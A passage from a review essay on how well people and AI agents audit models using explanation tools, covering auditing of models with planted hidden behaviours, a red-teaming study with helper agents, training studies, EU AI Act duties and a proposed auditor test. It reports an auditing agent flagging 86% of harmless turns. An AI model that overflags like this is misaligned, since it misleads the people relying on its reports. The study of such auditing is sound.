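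Karvonen and colleagues question whether auditors need the tool to come up with hypotheses. They described the language switching, the calculator case and two other examples to older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For each example, at least six of ten lists had the published cause among the first three. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the task easier. Still, an auditor who has already found a strange behaviour could start by asking a language model for possible causes, then use tools and experiments to choose between them.

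### Why planted and natural behaviours give different answers

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour through narrow extra training leaves unusual content in a model's activations. In the models with a secret word, an auditor can look at the token where the model's answer begins and flag any concept that the conversation doesn't mention. With an ordinary behaviour, such as the mistake about the random numbers, the cause is already in the prompt. A tool that reports "max" and "min" only repeats what the auditor can already read there, so the auditor still doesn't know that the names caused the error.

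This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. AuditBench agents had to discover an unknown behaviour and could question the model about any clue. Readers in the CHIVE study already knew the behaviour, judged one possible cause, and couldn't run experiments. A list of topics is more useful for discovering a behaviour than for judging its cause. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask agents to discover ordinary behaviours, or to judge claims about planted ones.

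The language-switching case suggests that whether someone planted a behaviour may matter less than whether its cause lies in the prompt or in training. Faulty training data caused this behaviour by accident, and the descriptions mentioned Russian when the prompt gave little reason to. CHIVE includes only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can change, so it would tend to miss causes of this kind. One case can't prove the point, but it is a reason for auditors to use these tools mainly to look for content that the conversation doesn't explain.

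Success with planted behaviours also varies by the kind of model. In AuditBench, the internal tools helped with only one of the four kinds, and nobody knows which kind most resembles a model with a serious hidden fault. The average improvement across models with planted behaviours therefore poorly predicts how much a tool will help in a real audit.

### Do results for AI readers apply to people?

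None of these studies gave the same tool output to both people and agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that agents are an imperfect substitute for human auditors because only some of their failures resemble human ones. For instance, agents can lose track of what they have done during a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't. But an agent can read thousands of feature labels, most of which a person might skip.

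Some failures by agents and people look alike. Agents with test summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own, and people with saliency maps in the study by Im and colleagues overlooked a simple pattern in a model's answers. This similarity doesn't show that people would miss the same faults as an agent.

The descriptions in the CHIVE study affected its three AI readers differently. They barely affected GPT-5.5, sharply lowered Gemini's score, and made Opus more reluctant to accept claims. If the effect of an explanation varies this much between AI systems, there is little basis for predicting its effect on people. A fluent and detailed account might instead make a person more willing to accept claims, as empty explanations did for users of the diet app.

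If agents do the auditing, results from tests of agents apply directly, but people still have to judge what the agents report. One of the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to review. In AuditBench, a person would receive ten guesses from the agent, most of them probably wrong. A test of how well people judge such reports should include some reports on models with no planted behaviour.

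## How auditors are trained and qualified

Most people in the experiments with human readers had only a short introduction to the displays they had to read. A working auditor can spend days learning a tool, so she may avoid some of their mistakes. Four kinds of preparation could help her, each against a different mistake:

| Preparation | What the lender's auditor learns | A mistake it could prevent |
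|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | Postcode can stand in for ethnicity | Accepting postcode as an ordinary financial detail |
| Knowledge of machine learning | A model can be accurate on test data while relying on a spurious feature | Treating high accuracy as proof of good reasons |
| Knowledge of the explanation method | A Shapley bar contains a share of the effects of combinations | Subtracting the postcode bar from the estimated risk |
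| Practice with feedback | Which of her own conclusions about known models were wrong | Repeating an error that she can't see |

People often have one kind of expertise without the others. Some of the legal experts consulted by State and colleagues, for instance, knew the law on automated decisions but struggled with the SHAP plots.

The main facts about an explanation method can be stated in a few sentences. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a medical review, covers SHAP, LIME and saliency maps in one paragraph, including the warning that LIME's results can change depending on how the tool alters the input.

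An auditor also needs to know which settings produced her chart. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes two settings of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. When a feature is missing, one setting follows every branch of the tree and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. The other fills in values from a background sample, which breaks any link between the missing feature and the known ones. The two settings can produce bars of different sizes.

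### General knowledge of AI

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested how well HR managers interpreted dashboards that recommend job applicants. It grouped the managers by how much they knew about AI and compared their scores with and without a list of the criteria that the model considered essential:

| Knowledge of AI | Average score without the criteria | Average score with the criteria |
|---|---|---|
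| Low | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.68 | 2.20 |
| High | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The list significantly lowered scores in all three groups, and the managers who knew most about AI started with scores no higher than the others'. They did benefit from a different display, which listed the factors that had influenced a recommendation. The managers had acquired their knowledge of AI before the study, so the study can't show what a course would have achieved.

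People may also fail to use what they know. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed a model's wrong recommendations although they could usually do the task alone. They had information showing that the model had very low confidence, and enough expertise to understand it. In the experiments on correct charts, readers with a technical background were not significantly better than others at recognising what a chart leaves out. The professional fraud analysts were no more accurate than other participants.

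### Tutorials built from a model's own patterns

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested whether a short tutorial can teach people the patterns a model has learned. They ran three preregistered experiments, each with 480 online workers, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews in a dataset where the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake. A simple linear model classified 86% of the reviews correctly.

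The first experiment compared five tutorials with no tutorial. One was a list of guidelines, for instance that fake reviews tend to dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Three others each consisted of ten example reviews. Participants guessed whether each review was fake, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the model's ten most important words, with red for signs of a fake and green for signs of a genuine review. The researchers chose the examples at random for one of these tutorials, to cover as many important words as possible for another, and to repeat important words at intervals for the third. The fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the examples that repeated important words.

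Participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. They averaged about 60% accuracy after a tutorial and less without one, but only the guidelines and the random examples made a statistically significant difference. Participants' group accounted for just 3.3% of the variation in their scores.

Participants' ratings did not reliably show which tutorial worked. About 90% of those who took the combined tutorial called it useful, but its advantage over no tutorial was not significant (p = 0.10). The random examples had a clearer effect on accuracy, but participants rated them significantly less useful than the combined tutorial.

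In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most people also had help while judging the new reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Blue highlights, which showed how important a word was but not which answer it supported, made no significant difference. Adding the model's answer, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve accuracy further.

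The third experiment provides the most direct evidence on training because it compared people given explanations and a tutorial with people given only explanations. The highlights came from either the linear model or BERT, a more accurate language model. BERT's highlights were produced with either LIME or attention, a built-in measure of how much weight the model gives each word. The tutorial improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlight and accounted for 4.9% of the variation in scores. The kind of highlight accounted for more, 13%, and those from the simpler linear model helped most.

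Better accuracy doesn't show that people understood the model. In a preliminary study, 16 engineering students thought aloud as they worked, and seven of the 12 who had studied examples memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the model associated particular words with fakes, and made up reasons that were easier to remember. An auditor trained this way might predict a model's outputs better but still report an invented reason for them.

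The model also happened to be right about all ten examples in the tutorials, so trainees never saw one of its mistakes. This gap matters more to auditors than to people judging reviews, because auditors need practice with models that are wrong and with models that are right for a bad reason.

Participants took the test immediately after the tutorial, on reviews of the same 20 hotels. The gains may have faded within days, and nobody knows whether they would carry over to other models. The training might even do harm elsewhere, since Lai and colleagues note that "Chicago" could be a specific point of comparison in a genuine review of a New York hotel.

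### Lessons about how the AI works

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified photographs of mushrooms. Participants had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. Some were shown explanations of the app's answers, some received a lesson on how the AI worked, some got both, and some got neither. The explanations marked influential parts of the photograph and showed similar examples.

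People with explanations made better choices and trusted the app more appropriately. Neither the lesson nor participants' knowledge of mushrooms or AI had a detectable effect on performance. If about 205 people received the lesson and 205 did not, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of just over a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The lesson taught people about the AI rather than what a heatmap can and can't show, so the result is weak evidence against training people in an explanation method.

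Two other studies tried to change how much people rely on a model. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) used lessons in machine learning, and *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used an exercise in debugging an AI system. Reliance matters for people who take a model's advice, but an auditor's main task is to find out what the model does.

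### Practice with feedback

Practice lets readers discover mistakes they would not notice by themselves. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice trials with feedback, but many with perfect maps still didn't work out the AI's rule. Twenty trials may be too few. Im and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants needed more examples to draw firmer conclusions.

In *CoAX* (2026), participants complete ten practice trials. In each, they predict a model's output without an explanation, predict it again with one, and then see the answer. They are later tested on 18 new cases with explanations and 18 without. Comparing the two sets could show whether what people learned about the model carries over to cases without explanations, or whether they still need an explanation each time. But everyone gets the practice trials, so the design can't show how much practice itself helps.

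The most relevant recent studies didn't test the effect of training people in an explanation method. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts interpreted three displays, including a Shapley chart, but the study was designed to assess usability and satisfaction. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw seven displays, including SHAP, LIME and heatmaps, with and without a text written by a language model. Such a text could replace some training if it stopped readers from drawing false conclusions, but the study measured how well people felt they understood the displays, not whether they read them correctly.

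There seems to be no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers taught one group to read SHAP plots or saliency maps, gave a comparison group no such teaching, and then checked what both groups believed about a model. Such a trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign 200 trainee auditors to an hour on Shapley values or an hour on machine learning in general. Both groups would then judge which statements a set of charts supports, once on the same day and again three months later. A final test with a different explanation method would show whether anything they had learned carried over to it.

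### AI agents as a substitute for training

If training is slow or ineffective, software might give novices some of the help they need. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never tried to provoke failures in AI systems. The students looked for faults in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents.

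One agent suggested prompts, a second flagged possible failures in the resulting conversation, and a third drafted the report. The students could edit or reject anything the agents produced.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 248 | 310 |
| Prompts that produced a failure | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Kinds of attack tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
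| Conversation turns rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The increase in success was statistically significant but uneven. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. Some of those 35 may still be able to benefit from the agents, because each student sent only about four prompts per session and could have failed by chance. Even if all 71 students had been equally skilled, chance alone would have left about 28 without any success.

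The students may also have learned something from the suggested prompts. Prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available, compared with 4.4% in the session without agents. Park and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate learning. Some students said the suggestions gave them ideas, and six said they felt anchored by them. One of the six began writing prompts in a similar style.

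The agents helped students find failures but may have made them worse at judging what they had found. The second agent flagged 275 of the 310 turns, although only 51 prompts had produced the intended failure. It therefore flagged at least 224 of the other 259 turns, or 86%. Some of those turns may have contained a different failure, but several students complained that the agent flagged harmless answers. The students nevertheless recorded the same type of failure as the agent on 264 of the 275 flagged turns. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

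An untrained auditor with such agents could therefore file more true findings and many more false ones. The study didn't involve explanations of a model's internals, so it can't show whether agents would help novices read them. It suggests that novices need training in checking an agent's conclusions, a skill similar to checking a chart. The four industry practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves.

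### What laws, standards and certificates require

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is non-binding guidance. Phillips and colleagues ask that a system give reasons for its outputs, that its explanations be meaningful and accurate, and that it operate only under the conditions it was designed for. They recognise that different audiences need different explanations. But all four principles concern the system, so a company could follow them without testing the people who read the explanations.

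The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because some of its articles concern the people who use a system. Credit scoring is one of the uses it classes as high-risk, as Damen, Wiersma and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, explain, so these articles would apply to the lender's model:

| Article | Main requirement | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 4, in the text adopted in 2024 | Companies that provide or use AI take measures to give their staff enough AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
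| 13 | The company using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available | 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Those people have the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |

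The later dates come from a 2026 amendment. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. The August 2028 date is for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment did not change what the human oversight duty requires. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

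Of these rules, Article 14 comes closest to requiring correct reading. But it doesn't specify how a company should check whether its staff interpret an output correctly, and a lender could respond with a course and an attendance record. Article 4 is even vaguer. In 2025 the European Commission proposed softening it into a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, and neither version includes a test.

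These articles also concern the lender's own staff, who oversee individual decisions. The Act lets providers of most systems in the third annex, including credit scoring, assess their own systems, so an outside auditor may never be involved. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessing body must employ people with relevant knowledge and experience, but the Act sets no exam in reading explanations. Damen and colleagues note that internal audits aren't mandatory either, although they think internal auditors can use explanations to check compliance. They warn that some explanation methods oversimplify complex models or give inconsistent results.

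In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline implements the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These could specify what auditors must be able to do, but they may cover only the controls themselves.

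Professional certificates test knowledge more directly. ISACA, an association for people who audit information technology, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised auditing or accounting qualification. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, AI operations and auditing techniques. A multiple-choice question could catch some misreadings, for example by showing a Shapley chart and asking which conclusion follows. But the candidate knows which chart to examine and sees the right answer among the options, so the question can't test whether she would notice an unknown fault in one of 40 models, or how many sound models she would wrongly flag.

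None of these laws, standards or certificates requires an auditor to demonstrate on models with known faults that she can read explanations correctly.

### A proposed qualification test

The proposed test described here would qualify auditors to draw conclusions about lending models from Shapley charts. Nobody has tried it, and its numbers are illustrative.

Candidates first take a two-day course on Shapley values. They practise on ten models and learn after each one what they got wrong. The course teaches which settings change a chart and which conclusions no chart supports, but nothing about the models in the test. Candidates must also know the fair lending rules.

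The examiners build lending models, some of which rely on a spurious feature such as postcode or the hour at which someone applied. To test each model, they change one spurious feature at a time in 1,000 applications and count how many decisions flip. A model is faulty if changing any one of these features flips at least 10% of decisions, and sound if changing each of them flips fewer than 1%. The examiners discard the models in between, as Adebayo and colleagues did in their tests with X-rays. They keep 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones, and don't tell candidates how many there are of each.

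For each model, the candidate gets charts for 30 applicants and may submit 50 edited applications. Five of the faulty models come with doctored charts that hide the fault. Five of the sound models ignore postcode, but their charts show a postcode bar because postcode is correlated with income. Candidates will get these ten models wrong if they believe every chart, but they can get them right by editing a few postcodes.

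The candidate clears or flags each model. If she flags it, she names the feature and describes an experiment that supports her finding. A flag on a faulty model counts as a hit only if she names the right feature. To pass, she needs at least 16 hits among the 20 faulty models and no more than 4 false alarms among the 20 sound ones.

If H is her true hit rate, F her true false alarm rate, and all models of the same kind are equally hard, her chance of passing is

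$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}H^k(1-H)^{20-k}\;\times\;\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}F^k(1-F)^{20-k}$$

The first sum is the chance of at least 16 hits, and the second is the chance of at most four false alarms.

| True hit rate | True false alarm rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Less than 0.01% |
| 70% | 30% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 92% |

Someone who guesses will almost never pass the test, but a candidate whose true rates exactly match the pass mark will often fail. Using more models would make the result more precise but lengthen the test, which already takes ten hours with 40 models at 15 minutes each. It would be fairer to let candidates try again with new models, up to a fixed number of attempts so that nobody passes through persistence alone.

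Regulators should set the pass mark according to how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an auditor who flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones examines 100 models, ten of which are faulty. She will flag about eight faulty models and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of her flags will be right. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to further tests, but not if it leads directly to a fine.

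A second, shorter exam paper checks whether candidates understand the charts, since someone could find many faults through edits alone. It contains 40 statements about correct charts for candidates to mark "true", "false" or "cannot infer", as in the test by Xuan and colleagues. For half of the statements, the right answer is "cannot infer". One of these might be "A small rise in this applicant's income would lower her estimated risk." The examiners should also give some candidates half of the models without charts. If these candidates do just as well on that half, the charts aren't helping them find faults.

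An auditor who passes a test with Shapley charts should take a new one before she relies on another method. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the mushroom study, found that similar examples improved people's decisions most, while Grad-CAM maps might help less than expected. Skill with one display may therefore not carry over to another. Auditors should also take at least a short retest when settings change within the same tool, such as when it uses new background data. They should repeat the full test with new models after a year, because none of the training experiments measured how long the benefits last.
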